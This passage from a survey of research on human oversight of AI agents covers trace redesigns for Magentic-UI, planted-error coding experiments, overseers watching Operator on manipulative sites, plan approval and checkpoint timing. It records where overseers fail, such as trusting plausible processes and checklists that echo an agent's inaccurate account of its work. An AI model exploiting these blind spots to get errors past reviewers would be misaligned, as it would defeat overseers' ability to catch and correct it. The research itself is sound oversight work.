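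Participants had trouble keeping up even though they paid close attention. They had to follow the web page and the chat at the same time, and many lost track of whether the agent was working, stuck or waiting for them. Seven of the 14 missed quick actions and couldn't accurately recall what the agent had done. Seven paused the agent to read at their own pace. This suggests a pause button is useful for understanding an agent as well as for stopping it. The simulated sessions had not shown this.

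These are still observations from a design exercise. The participants were learning an unfamiliar tool and operating it remotely on a researcher's screen, which may have made the agent harder to follow. The researchers didn't count how many errors people caught and missed. Each participant also built a different agent, so the study can't show which design makes errors easier to notice. Findings about particular mistakes may also soon be outdated, because a newer model might not make them.

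### What a wizard can still do

A live model is a poor choice when a real mistake would hurt someone, as with driverless shuttles, or when no existing model can do the job. A wizard is also useful when only one part of the system is missing.

Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro faced this situation when they tried to automate the assistant from the engine bracket study. GPT-4o could write helpful questions and suggestions but couldn't reliably time them. Gmeiner and colleagues therefore used a hybrid method in which GPT-4o wrote the messages while a hidden researcher decided when to request one and whether to send it. Participants saw the model's own wording, and the researcher recorded why each rejected message was wrong.

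In the first round, with five engineers, the model often misjudged which stage of the task someone had reached and gave irrelevant advice. Tests on recordings had not exposed this problem. The researchers then split the process into two steps, so that the researcher acting as the wizard could correct the stage before the model wrote a message. With five new engineers, the average design score rose from 1.6 to 4.4 out of 5, compared with 1.0 for engineers who had worked without an assistant. The wizard had to correct about half of the model's judgements and had also had more practice by then, so the higher score can't be credited to the model alone. An oversight tool tested this way could look equally good and then fail in use, when no researcher is there to correct it.

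Researchers also have more control with a wizard, who can make the same mistake at the same moment for every participant. A live agent may order four croissants for one participant and none for the next, which makes it hard to compare two interfaces. To keep the mistake realistic, researchers could record a real agent's failures and replay them to each participant. A wizard would take over when someone presses stop or gives a new instruction, since a recording can't respond.

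## Redesigning an agent's activity record: one project from observation to experiment

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the trace an agent shows its user, drawing on the agent's recorded work, including its real mistakes. They watched people use an existing agent, tried out three rough designs, and tested a more finished one against the original. Each of these three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. People using the final design found errors faster and felt more confident, but they didn't catch more wrong answers.

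### Small errors in a long record

The agent was Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that browses websites, runs code and handles files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways for the user to stay in control. The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit and must accept. The user can pause the agent at any time or take over its browser. The agent also asks for approval before steps that may be irreversible. Its developers marked each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible, and a language model judges the "maybe" cases.

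These controls are most useful to someone who has noticed a problem. To find out what people notice, the researchers asked participants to think aloud while running three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the outcome was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

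Most of the errors were small. In the pizza task, one participant added two side dishes and believed the trace, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, it couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

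The figures therefore show how often the person and the agent failed together, not how often the person missed an error. Some people saw a problem but couldn't fix it, while others decided not to try. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing but thought the list was "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

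The participants still found the system fairly easy to use. Its average score on a standard usability questionnaire was 74.58 out of 100, according to Mozannar and colleagues, who report the same sessions.

Many participants wanted to do other work while the agent ran and check the result afterwards, but they found the trace long and repetitive. The researchers' design challenge was therefore to help someone who returns to a finished task find any errors accurately and without needless effort.

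### How one assumption changes the answer

The aquarium task shows why such errors are hard to see. The family has two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and plans four visits a year. Suppose an annual family pass costs $300 and the two-year-old gets in free. Visitors from outside Washington State pay $40 per adult and $30 for the older child, while residents pay $30 and $20. On quiet days, residents get another $6 off each ticket. These prices are invented.

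| Assumption | Tickets for one visit | Tickets for four visits | Effect of buying the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family lives outside Washington | $110 | $440 | Saves $140 |
| The family lives in Washington | $80 | $320 | Saves $20 |
| The family lives in Washington and goes on quiet days | $62 | $248 | Costs $52 extra |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so checking the sums would reveal nothing. The family has to know which row the agent used.

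In the real sessions, the agent usually based its calculations on non-resident prices. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also changed from day to day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. The researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count would have classed more outcomes as wrong.

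Asking about every such choice would make the agent interrupt people constantly, so the researchers looked for a way to show these choices afterwards.

### Three rough summaries

They made three design probes, each of which summarised a finished task in a different way:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order.
- The citation design was a short text that gave the answer, the reasons for it and an outline of the process. Clicking on an underlined phrase opened the screenshots that supported it.
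- The specification consisted of two lists. Requirements were conditions that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had fulfilled. Assumptions were choices that affected the answer but were hard to foresee. In the aquarium task, a requirement might be that the total covers four visits, and an assumption that the family lives outside Washington.

The researchers wrote these summaries and highlighted the screenshots by hand, as in a Wizard of Oz study. They followed the trace even where it was wrong, so if the agent reported meeting a requirement that it hadn't met, they still ticked that requirement. Software that relied on the trace would make the same mistake.

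The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier sessions, judged whether Magentic-UI's answers to factual questions were correct. They could always open the full trace. Each design came with three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right verdicts on correct answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
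| Right verdicts overall | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Average time per question | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

The specification looks best on accuracy, but each design was tested with different questions, which may explain the difference. With the flowchart, people had to notice that a link to dog genome files was the wrong one, while with the specification they had to notice that a list of gyms within five miles of a museum included some that didn't qualify. The second error may be easier to spot.

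The scoring also differed between designs. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "insufficient information", and during the study the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable reply to some questions. They counted it as right for both of the wrong answers shown with the citation design, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. The gap between 39% and 65% is also small in absolute terms, at six verdicts out of 23.

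An agent saves little work if checking its answer takes as long as doing the task. For the specification questions, participants estimated beforehand that doing the task themselves would take about seven minutes on average, but checking the agent's answer took almost nine. Checking would probably be faster in ordinary use, because the measured time included thinking aloud and writing down reasons.

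### Why a sensible process hid wrong answers

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". People often judge a colleague's work this way when they can't repeat it all, and it works if good planners usually carry out their plans well. An agent, however, can plan sensibly and then overlook half a web page.

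A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it did them. It can still reveal a missing step. One participant rejected a list of hikes supposedly recommended by people with children because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern, with more encouraging results, in *From Review to Reuse*. They turned an agent's finished work into a diagram whose steps people could open, edit and run again. Twenty people reviewed tasks with and without the diagram. They gave the right verdict in 15 of 23 sessions with it, and in 7 of 23 with only the chat, a list of completed steps and the output.

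The diagram helped most when an error changed the diagram's shape. In one task, a badly worded request had sent two groups of news articles to the wrong places. Five of six people noticed the error with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. In another task, the agent had treated a fictional town in a job applicant's CV as a real European one. The diagram looked normal, and three of six people noticed the error with it, compared with two of six without it.

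Every task that Wu and colleagues showed contained an error, so anyone who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. The study therefore didn't test whether the diagram would also lead people to reject good work. Comparing sources seemed to matter more than any one display. People who checked one source against another, such as the request against the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the output.

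Hiding the process isn't a good solution either. One participant using the specification complained that the "context is very torn apart". People opened the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design.

They did like the list of assumptions, because it reminded them that the agent had chosen one path among several. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs made the result look certain.

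### A checklist linked to the evidence

For the final design, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the specification and put it next to the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant passage and screenshot and highlighted both. Another button opened the original website. The researchers again wrote the annotations by hand, following the agent's own account.

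They compared this design with a copy of Magentic-UI's usual display. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. This time, each question appeared with one display for some participants and with the other display for others, so difficult questions could not favour either display. Participants had about five minutes per question and could search the web freely. After each verdict, they rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

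The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 41 seconds less on average with the new design. Individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so g is 41 divided by 62, or roughly 0.66, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign in the table means the new design was faster.

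| | Usual display | New design | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because the study was small. The interval for time includes zero, so the faster error-finding could be due to chance, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Both calculations also treat every verdict as if it came from a different person, although each participant gave several, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

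The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display comes entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the usual one.

The change in confidence could matter more in practice. With the usual display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a correct one (5.0), so an organisation could have sent hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. With the new design, the ratings were 4.8 and 4.7, so confidence no longer helped separate approvals of correct answers from approvals of wrong ones.

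Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the green ticks may be partly responsible. The ticks are easy to see, and some were wrong because they repeated the agent's mistakes. One participant accepted an answer after deciding that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as a calculation or whether a screenshot matched the text. These checks don't catch omissions. In one case, the agent was asked which of Apple's directors had not held top executive posts when they joined its board. It named one person, but three qualified, and checking the evidence about that person couldn't reveal the other two. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

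### Preference, speed and accuracy

The project measured preference, speed and accuracy, which designers may expect to improve together. Preference indicates how people feel about using a display, speed indicates how much effort they need to reach a verdict, and accuracy indicates whether the verdict is right.

In each study, the designs did well on some measures but not others. People found Magentic-UI easy to use, but most of their aquarium answers were wrong. Among the rough designs, the specification was the most popular and had the highest accuracy, but it was also the slowest. The full trace came last on average when participants ranked it and the three designs by preference, but first when eight of them ranked the same four by how well they would support checking. In the final experiment, people worked faster and felt more confident but did not catch more errors.

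A plausible explanation for the last result is that links and highlights help people find the evidence for a claim, which saves time and makes the work more pleasant. To catch an error, a person also has to doubt the right claim or think of something that isn't on the screen, and a display built from the agent's own account helps little with either.

Other recent studies fit this explanation. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built software that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters. They compared it with an ordinary display with source links in a test with 14 people. The average time for a correct reply fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Participants replied correctly in 82% of cases, compared with 75% for the ordinary display, but this difference was not statistically significant. When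 the agent's answer was wrong, the figures were 68% and 61%.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) did find better accuracy. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time. With a redesigned display they were 38% faster and got 93% right, compared with 80% with the standard one. These questions tested whether people could find facts in the agent's activity record. A clearer layout can improve that more easily than it can improve people's ability to notice that the agent's answer is wrong.

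Users' preferences can also mislead designers about plans made before an agent starts work. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites earlier findings that plausible plans can lead to misplaced trust and that the plans people prefer don't reliably help them carry out a task.

A designer who measures only which display people like or how fast they work could therefore choose one that makes them more comfortable approving wrong answers. To find out whether a display improves oversight, researchers have to include answers they know are wrong and count how often people catch them. They also have to include correct answers, to check that people aren't just rejecting more of everything.

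### What a better agent would change

The answers in the study of rough designs came from Magentic-UI running on GPT-4o, released in 2024. The final experiment used GPT-5, released in 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so some findings are already out of date, particularly those on how often and in what ways the agent failed. Few people would now expect an agent to get the aquarium task wrong ten times out of twelve, or to stop at a heading without scrolling. The detection rates of 39%, 52% and 65% also depend partly on the model, because some mistakes are easier to notice than others.

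The findings about the readers should hold for longer. With both models, people accepted answers because the process looked reasonable, though they gave this reason less often in the final experiment. Their habit of checking the sums and trusting the rest doesn't depend on which model did the work.

A better agent might make fewer hidden assumptions, for example by finding the resident prices and asking where the family lives, but it can't know what nobody has told it. People also change their minds about what they want while the agent works, as several participants did after seeing a restaurant's menu, so someone will still have to decide whether the answer fits.

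A usable version of the final design would also need software to write the lists, and finding the assumptions may be the hardest part. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on records of real coding sessions. The models had to pick out a decision the user should check, and the researchers compared their choices with users' later objections. No model scored above 0.52 out of 1, even with a method for organising the evidence.

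If the software misses half of the important decisions, its list of assumptions could be worse than no list, because a short list looks reassuring. Two participants in the final experiment saw this risk and suspected that the interface had left something out when it listed few assumptions or none.

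## Controlled experiments on whether overseers catch errors

Researchers plant errors in an agent's work to measure how often people notice them. The redesigned trace by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't help people catch more errors. A larger experiment with programmers suggests one reason errors survive review: people usually check the agent's work, but often in ways that could not have revealed the error.

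### Interviews about not checking

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI (eight students and four working professionals) and asked them to recall times when they had accepted an AI's output without evaluating it carefully.

Some had done this on purpose, checking less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Others realised only afterwards that they had. One interviewee said that finding a citation of an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

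Several people described staying busy without evaluating anything. They approved commands, told the agent to fix whatever didn't work, and checked only whether the final result ran. The number of clicks or messages would therefore be a poor measure of how well someone oversaw the agent.

Dissanayake and colleagues drew on the interviews to design their experiment. They chose programming because they could test objectively whether code was correct, and they compared obvious and non-obvious errors.

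### Thirty-six programmers and six small functions

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each asked a coding agent to write six short functions, for tasks such as totalling members' bills or ordering a waiting list. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass hidden automatic checks before they could submit it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

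The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. After the first three tasks, which included one of each kind, participants saw how their solutions had done.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

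The billing task shows how a reasonable check can miss a defect. The function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. If a member pays $50 and gets all of it back, the faulty function returns $50 instead of zero. A test with a cancelled charge gives the right answer, which reassures the programmer, but it doesn't check how the function handles refunds. To find the defect, the programmer has to test a refund or read the code carefully.

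Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) | Total (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
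| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants ran only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, the output revealed the defect, but participants didn't realize what it meant.

People did better in the second round. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. They may have learned to test code, or they may have realized that the experiment was testing whether they caught errors. One participant said the first set of results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

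More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice at delegating work doesn't seem to replace programming skill.

### Feeling careful, looking careful and catching the error

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three meanings of "oversight" that are often conflated. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer could see them do, such as reading code, running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect. Someone who reruns the supplied billing example three times may feel and look careful but still submit a function that overcharges people.

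Software could prompt overseers at the right moment if some easily recorded signal revealed when their attention was slipping. The researchers therefore logged typing and cursor movements, tracked participants' eyes with smart glasses and measured their pulse. None of these gave a dependable signal:

- Typing speed, deletions and cursor movements didn't distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. Pauses did. People spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. But a keyboard log can't tell whether someone who has stopped typing is thinking about refunds or about lunch.
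- Across all the tasks, people's eyes came to rest on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the pattern reversed. The overall difference may therefore have come from differences between people.
- The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use, and the measurements from a smartwatch were similar whether people succeeded or failed. Signs of bodily arousal fell gradually during the session, perhaps because participants were settling in.

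People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. The same 16 people rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. They gave this rating afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

The time people spent is similarly hard to interpret. Tasks in which people fixed the silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Some of the extra time probably went into finding the defect, but some must have gone into repairing it, so making everyone wait ten minutes before submitting their code wouldn't necessarily help.

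### Whether a visible failure makes people more alert

The interviews had suggested that an obvious failure makes people pay attention again. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. People may become more careful after a failure and less careful again after a single success, but this result doesn't establish that.

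These published counts add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, but Dissanayake and colleagues report 40% for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35. Their task-level significance test gives p = 0.023. Recalculating it with 13 of 24 against 1 of 11 produces the same value, so the missing success probably belongs to the first group.

A more serious difficulty is that participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came *before* the visible failure in the same round. If their alertness had simply worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, so the fall to 9% needs another explanation. Chance is plausible because only six people were in that group. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for task difficulty, but those six could still have been unusually weak at spotting defects. The "before" group also wasn't entirely naive, because everybody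 had already seen a visible failure by the second round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and designers shouldn't yet build on it, for example by scheduling fake failures to keep people alert.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Errors can also come from the websites an agent visits. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 sites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or a confusingly worded question. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, let it continue as a sign of approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

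People avoided the manipulation more often as overseers on ten of the sites, equally often on four and less often on two. Tang and colleagues report 14 improvements because they count the four ties. When boxes were ticked in advance, for instance, the success rate rose from 33% to 80%.

Some of this success was due to the agent. In an earlier test on the same sites without an overseer, Operator had avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Overseers did worst on those five, with success rates between 25% and 82%, so returning a decision to a person evidently didn't ensure a good one. Overseers also avoided some manipulations by abandoning the task, which is safe but leaves the shopping unfinished.

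Watching the agent narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they watched the agent do, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and often missed what the agent did.

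Tang and colleagues compared overseers with people working alone, so their results can't show how much the overseer added to the agent. An older meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), shows why the comparison matters. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

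Both results can be true at once. If people get 70% of cases right, an AI gets 90% and the two together get 85%, the combination does better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone. The averages are out of date, because the experiments came before today's agents and mostly concerned single decisions. Comparing the combination with the AI alone is still the right way for an organisation to find out whether its overseers improve on the AI.

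### Approving plans and steps

Many agents ask for approval before they act. A high approval rate is hard to interpret because it can result from good plans or inattentive reviewers. *Waypoint* gives the example of a coding tool whose engineers approved 82% of the plans it generated.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. They varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

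Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. It improved one flawed plan, in which the agent had combined two currency trades into one step and so lost one of them, but it made the three good plans worse. With the alarm, the agent reached the right result in 89% to 95% of cases when people left its plan alone, and in 75% to 82% when they could edit it.

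Approving steps clearly helped only in the trip task, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, so more than three quarters of the people who went through that task step by step still ended up with the wrong trip.

Neither kind of involvement made people better at judging which plans to trust. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed plan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time, so its success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The damage to good plans is a more lasting concern, because a better agent produces more good plans.

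### Prompts to think first

Another approach is to make people think before they approve. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

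Before giving their final verdict, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed when it chose that step. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those prompted to imagine a failed step. The effect was small (Cramér's V was 0.19, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt, so the experiment gives a reason to prefer the first prompt to the second but doesn't show that either is better than none.

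A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw figures. It put the odds of a correct verdict with the assumptions prompt at 0.45 times the odds without a prompt. If 60% of people were right without one, only about 40% would be right with it. In the raw figures, however, the assumptions group was the most accurate of the four. The analysis also reverses the raw ranking of easy and hard tasks, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in it. If so, the prompt helped. Until they clear this up, designers can't use the result as evidence for or against the prompt.

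The people who answered both kinds of question found the prompts most helpful, but they weren't significantly more accurate than any other group.

### When to interrupt

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when an agent should stop and ask the user to check its work. Suppose an agent needs eight steps of 20 seconds each to fill a shopping cart and has a 0.875 probability of getting each step right. It completes the task without an error about 34% of the time (0.875⁸). If it makes a mistake at the first step and the user checks only at the end, it has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user checks after step four, it has to redo only four steps, which takes 80 seconds.

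Each extra check also costs time. For every possible place to stop, the model therefore adds up:

- the time the user needs to check the work so far;
- the expected time for the rest of the task if everything is right;
- the time to find the first error, redo the work from there and finish the task, weighted by the probability of an error at each step.

For example, the probability that the first error happens at step three is 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 10%. The software works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

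Forty-eight people used a simulated agent both with this schedule and with a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). The published statistics imply a standardised effect of about 0.46, close to the usual threshold for a medium effect. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early, but increased it by 4.5% when the agent went wrong late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the schedule.

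These results concern the time lost to errors, and Zhou and colleagues don't report what share of the errors people caught. They assume in their model that anyone who checks will recognise a mistake, but participants in their preliminary study failed to identify an error in five of 40 runs. Someone who approves a wrong step halfway through may be worse off than someone who checks only at the end, because the model treats everything before an approved checkpoint as correct and never returns the user to it.

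### What designers can do with these results

The programming experiment suggests that overseers need help choosing what to check. An interface that shows only "all checks passed" encourages people to stop checking. Dissanayake and colleagues propose listing what the checks covered and which requirements remain untested. In the billing task, a note that no test included a refund would have directed overseers to the defect. The researchers haven't tested this idea, and it requires software that can match tests to requirements.

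A designer could also ask the programmer to predict, before running the code, what a member should owe after a full refund. The screen would then show the predicted and actual totals side by side. This would help with the five cases in which people saw output that revealed the error but didn't recognise it. It would also add time to every task, including the many in which the code is fine.

Most of the missed defects came with high confidence, so an organisation would do better to assign second reviews by how much harm an error would do than by confidence, or to give the work to someone who knows the subject well. Approvals should come early enough to prevent wasted work, and the screen should make it as easy to keep a good plan as to change it.

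### What planted errors cannot show

The 39% figure comes from only six defects. Nine of the 12 programmers fixed the one in the billing task, but only one fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The same programmers could have scored much higher or lower on a different set of defects, so comparisons between groups that faced the same errors are more trustworthy than any overall detection rate.

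As in the Wizard of Oz sessions, frequent errors gave people a reason to stay alert. The programmers received faulty code in four of six tasks, and Zhou and colleagues put an error in six of seven runs. But nobody was going to use the code, and one programmer admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. It is therefore hard to say whether these experiments overstate or understate how well overseers catch errors.

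Unlike an agent's own mistakes, planted errors don't go out of date with the model, because the researchers choose them. But they may not resemble the mistakes of newer agents, and they always need an agreed right answer. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent sometimes booked a hotel that cost slightly more than another but had better transport connections. Some travellers would call that a mistake and others good judgement, so an experimenter can't tell whether a person who accepts the booking has missed an error.

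## Field studies of people who oversee AI as part of their job

People who oversee AI at work have to keep doing it after the novelty has worn off, alongside their other duties, and the errors they miss reach students, patients or customers. In experiments, participants oversee an AI for an hour or two, and usually nobody relies on the result. Researchers have followed university tutors for three months and cancer specialists for a year, and have interviewed software developers about their daily work. Makers of coding agents have also published figures on how often users approve an agent's actions or interrupt it.

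### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas and colleagues followed the eight tutors of a university statistics course. Its 159 students used an AI learning assistant every week to work through assigned exercises. Besides teaching tutorials and grading homework, each tutor had to comment on how the assistant should have behaved in at least five conversations a week. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the term, so the tutors skipped most of them.

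The lecturer didn't pass the tutors' comments straight to the assistant, because the plan was to find out first how good they were and how they might change its behaviour. The comments therefore had no effect on what students saw until week 9.

Faas and colleagues used action research, in which researchers try to improve a real situation and learn from what happens. In each cycle, the researchers study the problem, plan a change, make it, and examine its effects. Their study covers one cycle. The aim is to learn something that people in similar situations can use, not to establish a general law.

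One of the researchers sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings and took notes without joining in. The tutors attended one-hour workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, where they wrote down their experiences and arranged them by theme. They also filled in four questionnaires, which included ratings of the work on the five characteristics of the SMART model. Eight people are too few for statistical tests, so the researchers relied mainly on what the tutors said. None of the researchers helped run the course, which probably made it easier for tutors to complain.

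### What bothered the tutors in the first half

Tutors called the work "tiring", "boring" and "tedious", mainly because the conversations were so alike. Some found parts of it interesting. One compared commenting on the assistant's misbehaviour to "a dopamine hit", and another used the conversations to reflect on how they helped their own students. But a third tutor felt that this wasn't a tutor's job at all. Over the term, the tutors mentioned the work less and less in their meetings.

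They also couldn't see whether their comments made any difference, and they had good reason to doubt it. Seven of the eight raised this problem at the first workshop, and one said they "don't know whether it helps".

The third problem was that nobody had defined what the assistant should do. A learning assistant has to explain enough to help the student without doing the exercise for them. Tutors found it hard to decide how much explanation was right, and one said that commenting felt "like giving an opinion".

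Only one tutor's rating of mastery went up between weeks 5 and 9, although people usually feel more competent at a task as they practise it. The tutors had fewer complaints about autonomy and workload. They could largely decide when and how to review, and five conversations a week was manageable. One tutor complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

### Six changes in week 9

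The researchers then changed six things at once:

| Change | What it was meant to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Add variety and control by letting tutors select conversations, for example by length | Seven tutors valued the control, but the work still felt repetitive |
| Save for later | Give tutors more control over their time and workload | Tutors discussed it little; one saved conversations to talk over with colleagues |
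| Feedback inbox | Improve mastery by sending tutors comments on their reviews | One tutor valued it but wanted comments more often and in real time |
| Peer sharing | Connect tutors through a page where they could post conversations with a remark | Five tutors valued the contact, and one described "a sense of community" |
| Student messaging | Connect tutors with students by letting them write to a student about a mistake or misunderstanding | It created little connection, but some tutors used it to intervene more directly |
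| Change in the AI's behaviour | Let tutors see an effect by rewriting the assistant's instructions to reflect their comments | Tutors saw more purpose in the work, but still doubted that their comments mattered |

The filter was among the most popular changes because it let tutors concentrate on the conversations they found most interesting. But it can weaken oversight, because the dull conversations go unread and the assistant may be making mistakes in those too. Adding a few randomly chosen conversations to each tutor's list would reduce this risk, though the researchers didn't try it.

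Peer sharing resembled the "Board of Shame" from the grading workshops. Tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations unofficially on private channels, and the new page moved this habit to a place that the university could supervise. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that making the work more sociable for tutors also exposes students' conversations to more people. Students knew that tutors would review their conversations and could opt out.

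The messages to students created little personal contact because the tutor didn't know who the student was and the student couldn't reply. One tutor still felt that writing to a student gave them "more authority" to judge where things were going right or wrong. Another used the messages for something they weren't meant for, commenting on the assistant's individual replies. This showed the designers that the normal form lacked that option, since it only allowed a comment on a whole conversation.

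For the last change, the researchers looked for recurring themes in the tutors' comments and rewrote the assistant's instructions accordingly. They mainly told it to keep explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints. This was the only change to the assistant in the study that was based on the comments.

### Why the ratings and the remarks disagree

After the changes, mastery ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But at the second workshop, all eight still asked whether their work had any impact. One said comments weren't leading to "actual improvements in the responses of ALA", the assistant.

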